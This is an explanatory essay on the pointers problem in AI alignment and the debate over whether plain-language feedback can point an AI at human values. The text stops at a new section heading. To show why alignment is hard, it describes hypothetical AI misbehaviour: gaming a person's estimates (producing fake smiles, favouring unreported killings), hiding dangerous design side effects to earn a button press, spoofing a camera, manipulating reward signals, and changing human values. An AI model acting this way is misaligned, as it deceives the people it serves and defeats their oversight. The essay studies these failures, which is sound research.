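# The pointers problem and whether feedback in natural language solves it

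## Values as functions of things a person never observes

The pointers problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. A person may want her friends to be happy, but nobody observes happiness directly. It is a variable in her model of the world, and she infers it from faces, voices and much else. An AI has a different model, so before it can serve her wish, something must determine which part of its model, or of the world, corresponds to "happy" in hers. John Wentworth (2020) gave the problem its usual formulation in *The Pointers Problem* and called it "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". He made an exception only for AI that purely imitates humans, whose problems he attributed mostly to the shortcomings of humans themselves. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that ordinary English sentences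 would pick out the right variables in a sufficiently capable AI. Language models that carry out everyday requests have since strengthened the case for that answer.

### World models, latent variables and utility

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. A forecaster's simulation of the atmosphere is a world model, and so is the mostly wordless knowledge that leads a driver to expect brake lights ahead when the signal is red. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) points out that people also use world models to set abstract goals that go beyond what they currently perceive.

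A model of this kind contains variables, which are quantities that can take different values, and the relations between them. Some variables are observable, such as the temperature a doctor reads on a thermometer or the cough the doctor hears. The infection that causes both is a latent variable, which the model infers and never directly observes. Wentworth counts trees, rocks and cars as latent variables too, because only light reaches the eye and only vibration reaches the ear, so a person has to infer that these things exist and what their properties are. More data of the same sort would not always be enough to determine a latent variable. For example, even a perfect reasoner could not work out from a video of a tree where each of its atoms is.

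The agent also has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world according to how much the agent values it. An agent rarely knows the state of the world for certain, but it can still choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

### Wentworth's setup

Wentworth puts a textbook agent in the place of the human. The agent is Bayesian, meaning that it holds probabilities for the variables in its model and revises them by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Its world model is a causal graph, with a node for each variable and arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One node, A, is the agent's own action. With X for all the variables together and u for the utility function, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

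E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

which is the expected utility given that the agent sets A to a. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a discovery. Someone who sees a barometer fall should expect rain; someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not.

This stand-in has no biases or inconsistent wishes, and it sits outside the world it models, whereas a real person is part of the world she models. These simplifications help the argument because nobody can blame human bias or inconsistency for a difficulty that arises even for this agent.

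Wentworth also assumes that the agent evaluates its graph lazily, because a graph with a node for every person, tree and molecule would be too large for anyone to hold in their head. With lazy evaluation, a short program can define an infinite list by a rule that generates the entries, and then compute only the entries it needs. The agent evaluates its utility function in the same way. Suppose that utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, and that a decision affects only X₃. The agent compares f(X₃) under each option and ignores the rest of the sum. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gives the example of a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness he values but never needs to think about, because nothing he does affects it in any way that he could predict.

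Therefore, u can depend on variables that the agent has never computed and never will. The agent has no number in its head for how good the world is, so an AI with full access to the agent's head could not find one there.

The trouble comes from the assumption that the inputs to u are mostly latent variables, and that u depends on their true values rather than the agent's estimates of them. People want others to actually be happy, rather than just seem happy. Someone may hope that a man who disappeared ten years ago has had a good life since, and may never find out. The expectation in the formula is therefore only the agent's estimate of its own utility. The true value may never be known, if there is one.

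### The question of correspondence

Wentworth then asks which functions of which variables (if any), in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. He also asks what "correspond" means here, and how anyone could turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI or some other concrete thing outside the agent's head.

The name compares a variable in a person's model of the world to a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of another piece of data. People experience a tree as a thing in the world rather than as a variable in a model, so the variable seems to refer directly to that thing. The problem is to say what the variable refers to. More broadly, a pointer is any specification that picks out exactly one variable, whether it is a word, a set of examples or a location in a network.

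Some latent variables seem to correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a radically different world model could still notice it and realise that examining one tree yields information about others. The concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth wants a solution that handles both kinds of case, determining whether a latent variable corresponds to something and, if so, to what. Without one, he argues, it is unclear what it would mean to learn human values. He compares the situation to that of an AI that has to learn to imitate grep, a program for searching text, without access to any text.

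### When the AI optimizes the estimate

Wentworth's opening example is an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures from different possible worlds, which she then ranks. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. She sees only the pictures, and unless the AI already treats mass killing as worth showing, they will probably leave it out. She therefore ranks that world level with one without killing, although she would much prefer the peaceful one. Adding a few pictures of mass graves might not help. Most would come from news broadcasts, and she would rank them low, so her rankings would fit the rule that she dislikes worlds where mass graves appear in the news. An AI that follows this rule would favour killings that go unreported over those that make the news.

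In the terms of the setup, the AI has optimized E[u(X)], the person's estimate, when it should have optimized u(X). A small example puts numbers on the difference. An observer wants a friend to be happy, with a utility of 1 if the friend is happy and 0 if not. The friend is happy with probability 0.5. A happy friend smiles with probability 0.9, an unhappy one with probability 0.1, and the observer sees only whether there is a smile. By Bayes' rule a smile raises the observer's probability that the friend is happy to

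(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and the lack of a smile lowers it to 0.1.

An AI can take action A, which raises the probability that the friend is happy to 0.8, or action B, which leaves it at 0.5 but makes the friend smile 99% of the time, whatever the friend feels. The observer doesn't know what either action does and interprets smiles as before. Under A, the friend smiles with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the observer's estimate of the probability that the friend is happy averages 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69. Under B, it averages 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

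| What the AI does | Probability that the friend is happy | Probability of a smile | Observer's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Action A | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Action B | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Makes the friend happy for certain | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Ranking by the observer's estimate picks B, which does nothing for the friend. The last row is more troubling than the comparison between A and B. In this example the average estimate always equals 0.1 + 0.8 × (probability of a smile), so happiness counts only if it makes a smile more likely, and even an action that guaranteed happiness would rank below B. An action that made the friend miserable and produced the same 99% of smiles would tie with B for first place. Explaining A to the observer wouldn't change B's lead, because the average estimate for A would then be 0.8, which is correct, and B's would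 still be 0.89.

Only a true account of B would correct the ranking. An observer who knew the trick would learn nothing from the smile and would stay at 0.5. In general, a Bayesian agent's later estimates, averaged over everything it might see, equal its present one, so an agent whose model is correct has no reason to expect its estimates to mislead it. The error requires a gap between what the observer's model contains and what the AI can do. A capable AI will create many such gaps, because much of its usefulness comes from knowing things the person does not.

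One could instead drop the pictures and let the person rank the AI's possible actions directly. Wentworth grants that this might work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, an accurate model, and exact knowledge of where the AI's actions fit into that model. But people can't compute all the effects of an action, and their models may predict those effects wrongly. Some actions have no place in a person's model. A premodern thinker, for example, might not have had even the idea of genetic engineering. A model's accuracy is also usually measured by how well it predicts observations, but what matters for u is how well it estimates variables that nobody observes.

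### People one will never meet

One could also try to avoid the problem by ignoring what people report and inferring their values from what they do. Economists and psychologists have long known that this is difficult, chiefly because people are biased and their choices diverge from their stated preferences. Wentworth argues that behaviour would leave values badly underdetermined even without these obstacles. He writes of the happiness of people he will never affect, "I do value it", but none of his choices bear on it, so none can reveal how much he values it.

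A short derivation shows how general the difficulty is. Let O stand for what the agent observes. When it acts, it can go only by the expected utility given its observations and its action. Define a new function

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | O = o, do(A = a)]

in which the latent variables no longer appear, because the expectation has averaged over them. An agent with u′ in place of u makes the same choice on every occasion. Observing its behaviour therefore cannot show whether it cares about the latent variables or only about observations and actions. In the smile example, one person values the friend's happiness and another values smiles as such, at 0.9 for a smile and 0.1 for none. The two behave alike for as long as neither learns of tricks such as B. An AI that had studied either of them could settle on the version with smiles, fit every past choice perfectly, and then choose B.

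Even for the people a choice does affect, it reveals little about how much the chooser values what happens to them. If a donor can give a dollar to any one of a hundred people and picks one, the choice shows only that the donor ranked that person highest, not how much the donor values a dollar going to each of the others.

The argument needs only that some values concern things beyond a person's influence, and the case of the man who disappeared ten years ago provides one. One objection is that people's donations show they value the happiness of distant strangers less than they profess, and that an AI should go by the donations. This may well be right about some people, but the argument does not depend on how much they value strangers' happiness.

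### Ghosts, and the AI's dilemma

Wentworth's remaining case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which may not exist. She wants them to actually be happy, not just to seem happy to her. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, thought this example had caused confusion because a quick reading suggests that if there are no ghosts, an AI need do nothing for her and no harm is done. Demski therefore gives a harder version, in which someone's whole moral framework, including honesty, diligence and the prohibition on murdering relatives, rests on keeping the ghosts of the ancestors happy. If she learns that there are no ghosts, it is no longer clear which of her values still apply, and she may not trust her own first reaction to the news.

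The ghost example illustrates a dilemma that Wentworth regards as the core of the problem. Strictly, the AI should maximise E[u(X)] given its own action, with the expectation taken under the person's model, because u is defined only in that model. But the person's model may predict badly, and an AI that adopted it would adopt its errors too. If the AI instead keeps its own, better model, that model may contain no variable that u could take as an input.

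Both horns of the dilemma appear in the smile example. The observer's model contains neither the effect of A nor the trick in B, so an AI confined to that model would have no basis for choosing between them. If the AI instead uses its own model of muscles, hormones and firing neurons, it correctly predicts every physical detail of the results of A and B. But it still can't fill in the table's column for the probability that the friend is happy unless something specifies which pattern of firing neurons counts as "happy". The example took that column for granted. Wentworth notes that his own account of the hidden genocide does the same, because saying that the AI optimized an estimate instead of the real value assumes that there is a real value from which the estimate can differ.

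Engineers cannot solve this problem by improving the AI alone. Jacob Steinhardt had warned earlier that when a system treats a person's values as a latent variable in its own model, flaws in that model can badly distort what it learns. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because the inputs to the values are latent variables in the person's model, and an AI designer has no choice about that. Even if the AI's model were flawless, some of the person's variables would still correspond to nothing.

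The dilemma is stated for an agent with one fixed model, and a reviewer who commented beneath Wentworth's post objected that people learn. They have something closer to a prior, a spread of probability over many possible worlds, some of which may closely resemble the AI's picture. On that view, a person's values can survive a change of model because they never belonged to a single model. The same reviewer conceded that someone must then explain how one utility function applies to every hypothesis in the prior, which raises the question of correspondence again. The dilemma also need not hold for all variables at once. It is a minor problem for trees but a serious one for ghosts, and its practical importance depends on where the variables people care about most, such as happiness, fairness or consent, fall between the two.

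In 2020, Wentworth doubted that a "true" utility exists in any meaningful sense. He and David Lorell later went further in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, claiming that human values are "fictional" in roughly the way that Harry Potter is. In their view, people can learn about values and hold beliefs about them, but values do not represent any physical thing, and people see them only through the reward signals that their brains receive. If they are right, it is possible to find what "happy" refers to, but not a physical object that is "my values".

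### Where the question came from

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) raised this question before it was named the pointers problem. The paper considers a single agent that changes its mind about what the world contains. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model treats as existing, and an ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. The paper's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal.

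Defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs avoids the crisis, because those inputs do not change when the agent's model does. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward that arrives through an input channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build agents care about changes in the environment. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

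de Blanc's alternative is a translation. Let U be a utility function on the states of the old ontology O₀, and let φ map each state of the new ontology O₁ to a probability distribution over old states. Then U applied after φ is a utility function on the new ontology. The work lies in choosing φ. de Blanc looks for a φ, and a second map running the other way, such that each model can stand in for the other as nearly as possible: translate a state, let the other model predict the result of an action, translate back, and the answer should be close to what the first model would have predicted unaided. The two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. The method adds up the disagreements, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and searches for the maps that make the total smallest.

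In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four places, wants to be at the right-hand end, and can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places (0.503 to 0.496), so the goal carried over to the right-hand end, as intuition suggests it should. de Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The example is also easier than the general problem, because the agent can sense when it is at the right-hand end, so matching sensory data does much to determine where the goal belongs. Sensory data can't do this for a goal such as a friend's happiness, because a happy friend and a friend with a fixed smile look the same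 to the senses.

The phrase came from Demski, who had been writing about "stable pointers to value" for some time before 2020. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) considers an AI that learns from examples what building a bridge is. If it learns to recognise bridge-building in its camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Trainers can add such tricks as negative examples, but they cannot foresee all of them. A better design first learns a model of the physical world and then defines the goal on the states of that model, which are latent variables. A video then does not count, because no bridge is being built. This design can also go wrong, since humans labelled the examples, and the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "what humans labelled as building a bridge" fits them at least as well as the intended one. No further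 example can rule out this hypothesis, because humans would have to label that example both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

Wentworth took the name from Demski's posts, but said he was not entirely sure they had the same thing in mind. He came to the problem through economics. While reading about the theory of the firm, he was struck by how often it is impossible to tell, even afterwards, who made a mistake, which makes it hard to reward people fairly. He then considered cases where one cannot tell afterwards how good an outcome was. In his example, a person pays to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque at the last minute, she has lost what she paid for and may never know it.

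Wentworth differed from de Blanc mainly in comparing a person with an AI, rather than one agent before and after a discovery, and in using causal graphs rather than machines with a finite list of states. A reviewer commenting on his post thought the question important "but not that novel". Demski was more positive and credited the post with articulating a specific problem in a way that nothing else quite did.

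### Six problems under one name

By January 2021 people were using the phrase for several different things, and Demski drew up a list:

- Goodhart's law: a nearly correct measure of value is rarely good enough, because over-optimization drives the measure and the real thing apart. Demski treats this as background, the reason why a pointer has to be right.
- Amplified values: people cannot evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimize their evaluations, so someone has to say what a better evaluation on their behalf would be.
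- The compressed pointer problem: nobody can write out human values in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the system towards learning them.
- Identifiability: many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right one, as Stuart Armstrong had shown.
- Ontology mismatch: even a perfect transcript of a person's values would use variables for which the AI's world model may have no counterpart.
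- Wireheading and manipulation: an AI with the task of satisfying human values, and still unsure what they are, may have an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski judged that Wentworth mainly meant ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in. The cases support this reading. The ghosts are a clear example of mismatch. The genocide that the pictures leave out is largely a matter of amplification, since a person who could examine the whole world would have ranked it correctly. The case of people one will never meet is closer to the identifiability problem, although Demski's idea of amplified values involves lazy evaluation, which lets a person value such people without ever thinking of them.

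The distinctions matter for any claim that words solve the pointers problem. A word is about as compressed as a pointer can be, and if an AI already has the concept of happiness, the word "happiness" may be all it needs to find it. That would go far towards solving the compressed pointer problem, but it would not help an AI that lacks the concept. The AI also would not learn from the word how a wiser version of the speaker would apply it to a case the speaker has never considered. Demski declined to say that the six together make up the whole of outer alignment, the task of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. He preferred to call the pointers problem a view of that task that emphasizes pointing.

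The pointers problem is still open. An August 2026 survey of open problems in alignment lists it under value learning, with a separate entry on whose values should count.

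## The argument that words supply the pointer

In a 2020 comment on Wentworth's post, Richard Ngo asked why ordinary English would not solve the pointers problem. He wrote that a highly capable AI would probably understand very well what he meant by his words, and would probably also understand what a more intelligent version of him, with more coherent concepts, would want those words to refer to. The second claim matters because people's concepts don't settle every case. A woman who wants her friend to be happy may never have decided whether cheerfulness based on a false belief counts, and the AI Ngo describes could work out how she would decide on reflection.

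The comment is two sentences long and leaves most of the argument unstated. Set out in full, the strongest version has four premises:

1. A capable AI has variables in its world model that match the human concepts on which people's values depend.
2. Human words pick out those variables.
3. Training on those words changes how the AI acts with respect to those variables, and not with respect to something merely correlated with them.
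4. Where the AI has no matching variable, language can repair the gap.

If all four are true, a trainer can tell an AI to care about her friend's happiness, and the AI will come to act on happiness itself. If it misunderstands and starts producing smiles, she can tell it that she didn't mean smiles. Nobody has to define happiness mathematically or locate it in a network of billions of numbers. This would remove Wentworth's conceptual barrier, though people would still have to decide what to ask for and whose wishes count.

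If premise 1 is false of some concept, the word has nothing in the AI to refer to, and success then depends on whether language can teach the AI the concept. If premise 2 is false, the AI has the right variable but the word picks out a similar one. Researchers might still find the right one another way, such as by examining the inside of the network. If premise 3 is false, the problem is harder to notice. The AI could discuss happiness with more insight than its trainer and still act on whatever earned approval in training, so no conversation about happiness would reveal the fault.

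If premise 4 is false, language fails for values that involve things like ghosts. Wentworth thinks a general method for matching variables across models is probably possible if it can return an error in such cases. This would at least keep the AI from guessing. Abram Demski was more hopeful about these cases, because people revise their ontologies all the time and have views about how to do it well. One participant in the discussion proposed that an AI should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use the adjusted concepts. Demski agreed, but recalled that in 2018 many readers had wanted an AI to use its own, better concepts instead.

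### The exchange between Ngo and Wentworth

Wentworth replied that an AI could know what he meant without doing what he meant. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximise how often he pushes a button, and he promises to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what he intends, it will give him a design with side effects he is unlikely to notice until he has pushed the button, because its training rewarded button pushes.

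Ngo accepted all of this but said that it concerned a different problem. Wentworth's post had asked which variables in another model correspond to the ones in a person's, and Ngo held that English sentences answer that question. He suggested the name "motivation problem" for the remaining task of getting the AI to care about a variable once it has been found. Ghosts cause no trouble at that stage. On this division, alignment consists of the pointers problem, which words solve, and the motivation problem.

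Other readers doubted even that. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that Ngo had stated the claim without arguing for it. He suggested that an AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out most construction details in order to capture the most efficient way of producing fusion, while his own concept was more concrete and included safety guidelines. He and the AI would then be using the same term for different things, as successive theories in physics have done with "gravity".

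A further comment distinguished two abilities that people might call understanding what someone means. One is translation, in which the AI knows, for each thing in the speaker's model, which part of its own model refers to the same thing in the world. The other is predicting how people will respond to words and using words to get responses from them. Greater competence improves prediction, but Ngo had given no reason to think that it also brings translation. An AI could correctly predict which designs a person will call safe without having any variable that matches what the person means by safety.

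Wentworth's own complaint was about the word "find", because even if the AI has a variable for what he means, people need a way to indicate which variable it is before they can build a feedback signal around it. Ngo answered with a thought experiment in which a person talks to an alien about happiness until they agree completely on what the word refers to, but the alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. If that counts as a pointers problem, Ngo said, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts. He described four more aliens to show how much a sufficient pointer would also depend on the listener's psychology.

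| Alien | What makes it act as people wish | Sufficient pointer, according to Ngo | Remaining task, according to Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It already obeys any command it understands | A precise English phrase | Include everything the speaker cares about that the alien would not guess |
| B | Reward and punishment | A few labelled examples | Choose examples that reward the intended thing in every relevant respect |
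| C | Neurosurgery | A particular cluster of neurons | Find the right neurons and make sure that the match is robust |
| D | Millennia of artificial selection | A millennium of supervision | The same as for B, with less help from what the alien already assumes |

Ngo concluded that a pointer able to make an AI do what people mean looks more like a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth thought the four cases shared the same core task of pointing to the intended thing and nothing else. He left several other parts of alignment out of the pointers problem, including inner alignment, the question of whether an AI trained on a good objective ends up pursuing it. He restated the problem as specifying what one means well enough to get an AI to do it, assuming that somebody can make an AI follow a specification.

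Premise 3 therefore contains two tasks. The feedback has to reward happiness and nothing that merely accompanies it, and the AI has to end up caring about what the feedback rewards. Wentworth counts only the design of the feedback as part of the pointers problem, whereas Ngo assigns both tasks to motivation. Much of their disagreement is about how to classify these tasks, and neither denies that both are necessary.

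The comparison between the two aliens also applies to language models, though neither writer made this point. A language model that carries out requests in plain English looks like alien A, for which a precise phrase is enough. But its developers made it obedient partly by rewarding some outputs over others, which is how one would treat alien B. If those rewards favoured the appearance of obedience, the model would only seem to be like alien A, and a precise phrase might not be enough.

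### What a trainer can do that a genome cannot

One reader asked Wentworth whether the human reward system specifies its targets as exactly as he was demanding, given that people end up with values. Wentworth replied that anyone building an AI still needs to know which values they are aiming for. The comparison with human biology is still useful, because genes had to make people care about things like family and status, even though a brain has no concepts of these when its genes begin to build it.

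In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot do this directly. He assumes that the cortex begins more or less random, so nobody could predict where a given concept will form or how the brain will encode it. A gene could help wire up a circuit that responds to cute faces, because signals from the retina arrive along predictable nerve cells, but it could not wire up one that fires whenever a person thinks about death or about cheating on a partner.

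Turner considered whether concepts form in predictable positions relative to one another. But the brains of people born blind have a very different layout, so a circuit that relied on the usual position of the concept of a person would miss it. If people cared about each other because of that circuit, those born blind would lack something important to their concern for others. Turner initially put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to Ngo and later cut it to 3%.

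Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, had already described the difficulty as a symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022), he gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark has to trigger an innate desire for other people's good opinion, but the listener learned everything about Rita, politics and grammar after birth and stored it as unlabelled patterns of neural firing. Byrnes returned to the difficulty in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he updated as a preprint in May 2026. There he compares learned concepts to a vast number of unlabelled data entries that must still trigger the right instincts.

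Byrnes thinks that evolution found indirect ways around the problem, and illustrates this with newly hatched geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector in an old part of the brain signals that something like a mother is in view. A separate circuit learns the appearance of whatever the gosling is looking at, then stops learning for good. The genes fix where this circuit's output goes, so the gosling's instincts can use it. The detector is crude, and a gosling that sees a boot at the wrong moment may follow the boot. In people, the sight of someone being punched in the stomach may trigger a faint version of the viewer's own cringe, which innate circuits can use as a sign of what the other person feels. Byrnes offers these as sketches of the kind of mechanism to look for, and does not claim the details are correct.

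One commenter on Turner's post proposed pointing by examples. The genome could store the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. The commenter thought this method would probably work on many current neural networks, but doubted it would keep working on a superintelligence with very unfamiliar concepts. Turner considered such schemes possible in theory but unlikely in practice. His collaborator Quintin Pope added that concepts such as death vary too much between cultures for stored examples to identify them. The commenter replied that the essentials are the same everywhere, since all cultures agree that dying sharply reduces a person's ability to influence the world.

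*The heritability of human values* (2022) made the more basic objection that genes build hearts and retinas without reading back the finished design, and that there is no reason to expect values to be different. Pope replied that he and Turner did not deny that genes influence values. They were arguing that an innate circuit has great difficulty finding a concept inside a world model the brain has learned, so the influence must work in some other way.

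Turner drew the comparison to show that the two situations are similar. Before training, engineers who want an AI to value trees cannot write a program that measures how many trees the AI believes there are, because they don't know where its concept of a tree will be. The argument from language relies on a difference in timing. A genome is complete before the brain has learned anything, but a trainer can wait until the AI has the concept and then use the word "tree". The trainer also knows where the word enters the network, just as the genome fixes where signals from the retina arrive. Training on text has connected the word to much of what the AI knows about trees, so the trainer can activate the concept without knowing where it is.

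Parents can use words too, but Byrnes has pointed out that they are otherwise in a much weaker position than AI developers. They have no direct access to a child's reward system and cannot read a child's thoughts. Developers choose an AI's rewards and can inspect its internal workings, though imperfectly.

This supports premise 2 well but premise 3 less, since evoking a concept is different from attaching a reward to it. When a parent praises a child for being kind, the child may think of both kindness and the praise, and either could become the thing the child seeks. The gosling that follows the boot has made this sort of error. The comparison also suggests that words may not be necessary. Most people care about others even though no gene specifies that concept in words, and Turner and Pope hoped to find out how that happens and adapt the method for AI. But evolution can work despite many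 failures, and developers of a powerful AI would want a much more reliable method.

### Choosing a goal from what the AI has learned

Seth Herd turned the advantage of timing into a general strategy. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (Herd, 2024) proposes letting the AI learn by any effective method and then choosing its goal from the concepts it has formed. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system learns to behave in ways that bring more reward, and any goal it acquires has to emerge from those rewards. Herd expects the concepts to be richer when they come from prediction, because the system can learn from every detail it predicted wrongly, while a reward is a single number.

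He illustrates the difference with a human trying to teach an alien what "kindness" means. After seeing many scenes of people helping each other, the alien might settle on something close but wrong, such as slightly condescending charity. The human would be more likely to succeed if they could read the alien's mind and say "that!" whenever it thought of kindness, and more likely still if the two shared some language and could talk about the word.

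Herd names three proposals of this kind. In Byrnes's plan for agents trained with rewards, developers set the part of the agent that evaluates outcomes to favour a concept they have picked. Wentworth's "retarget the search" would take a network that has developed its own goal-directed search process and direct that process at a chosen concept. For agents built on language models, developers can state the goal in English. Only this last proposal uses words to point to the goal, while the others need somebody to find the concept inside the network, as with alien C.

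Herd believes that choosing goals in this way removes the worry about inner alignment, because developers install the goal directly instead of hoping that training produces it. That seems right only where they can install it. A sentence in a prompt works as a goal only if the AI already acts on such sentences, and it has to be trained to do so. A reader of Herd's post also questioned the contrast with reinforcement learning, since rewards may also select among concepts that a model has already learned. Herd agreed that training on human approval could be selecting goals too, but poorly specified ones, such as doing what people like in those contexts. An AI with that goal pursues people's estimates, which is the error in Wentworth's opening example.

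Herd acknowledges other difficulties. Developers may choose the wrong concept, or a concept that works well now may generalise badly to very different circumstances. A concept's functional meaning can also change if any part of the network keeps learning. Herd would not trust current language models to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he would trust them with a modest goal, such as making sure that a particular team can shut them down for adjustments. With such a goal, developers have less to convey in words, and people can still correct the AI later.

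### Language as a necessary condition

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He draws on economics to reach this conclusion, treating alignment as a principal–agent problem, the kind that can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as an employer does to an employee.

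LaCroix concludes that missing information is the underlying cause of such a problem. Conflicting interests are not enough to cause it. In a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent act exactly as the principal would. Conflicting interests are not necessary either. Suppose one player picks a number, the other has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. Their interests are identical, yet they will usually lose if they cannot communicate. Complex values require a correspondingly rich means of conveying information, and LaCroix thinks natural language is uniquely suited to this because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

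Watching what people do is a poor substitute for talking to them. Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, as Wentworth also showed in discussing people one will never meet, and an AI might have to watch for a long time to learn what it could have found out with a single question. Values also change over time, which is another reason to keep talking. Ngo's comment gave no reason to prefer words to other pointers, and this argument supplies one.

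The argument is weaker when it treats the whole problem as one of information. A contract controls an agent because the agent wants the payment or fears the penalty, and because a court can enforce the terms. In the model, the agent is already motivated. An AI's motivation has to come from training, which is the difficulty Wentworth's button raises. The fusion generator example also involves what economists call hidden knowledge, since the AI knows something about the design that the person does not. A shared language would let the AI disclose the side effects but would not give it a reason to.

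LaCroix says that language is not sufficient for alignment. He also denies that large language models justify optimism, because he thinks they manipulate the forms of words without grasping their meaning. But his own argument does not require such a grasp. He allows that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems caused by missing information. If so, premise 2 depends on whether a model uses a word in a way that reliably tracks what the speaker cares about, regardless of whether the model really means anything by it.

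### Moral judgement in language models

In 2023, after OpenAI had released the language model GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than expected. Writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had emphasised how hard it would be to specify human values, which meant pinpointing valuable outcomes for an AI and distinguishing them from the rest. Barnett held that GPT-4's answers could now distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as accurately as an ordinary person's, so an engineer could refer to something close to human values with a very short program that queries the model about what is good. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of human values, and he agreed that getting an AI to care about them was a further difficulty.

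Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He had stressed how complicated human wishes are because all of that complexity has to get into the AI's preferences. Having it in the AI's predictive model is necessary for that but nowhere near sufficient. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might include ball bearings, but improving them should not make anyone more hopeful about building one.

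Another reply was that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what is good. That program is short too, and it doesn't make alignment any easier. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison unfair. A person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself, working from the same world model and following its reasoning at every step. This advantage supports premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't show that the rest of the AI would act on the language model's answer.

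Nate Soares, also of MIRI, questioned whether the answers would be good enough even for an AI that did act on them. GPT-4 can say what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre, but in his view the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that remain good when a very powerful system optimises for them, and no number of sensible answers to ethical dilemmas provides such concepts. When Barnett objected that ordinary people can surely single them out, Soares said that they cannot do it directly, or in a form that one could connect to a superintelligence.

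Soares preferred an indirect pointer, under which the AI would pursue whatever careful people would conclude is worth pursuing. He warned against replacing those people with a language model's picture of them, since small flaws in how the model represents human reflection could lead to large differences in the outcome. This warning is relevant to the second half of Ngo's original comment, which relied on the AI to know what a wiser version of the speaker would mean. Soares thought that choosing what to aim for was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was directing an AI at anything at all.

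The distinction between understanding and caring can seem too hasty when applied to existing systems. One participant asked how anybody knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Developers originally trained it to predict text, but that alone does not reveal what goes on inside it, and its behaviour changes when they train it to be more helpful or less flattering. The participant took these changes as evidence of control over a model's motivations. This evidence is limited, as with Wentworth's button, because an AI that cared only about approval would also become more helpful if its trainer rewarded help.

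A more technical comment in the same discussion explains why better understanding might not reduce this ambiguity. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the feedback, with simplicity measured by the number of bits needed to pick out the goal given the AI's world model. Say that "what people value" takes 40 bits and "what people approve of" takes 35, and that both fit the feedback equally well. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, approval is favoured by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. A better world model might reduce the figures to 12 and 7 bits, which makes both goals far easier to pick out but leaves the odds at 32 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. To improve the odds, a word would have to make the intended goal easier to pick out relative to its rivals, or come with feedback that the rivals don't fit.

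## Whether an AI's variables match human concepts

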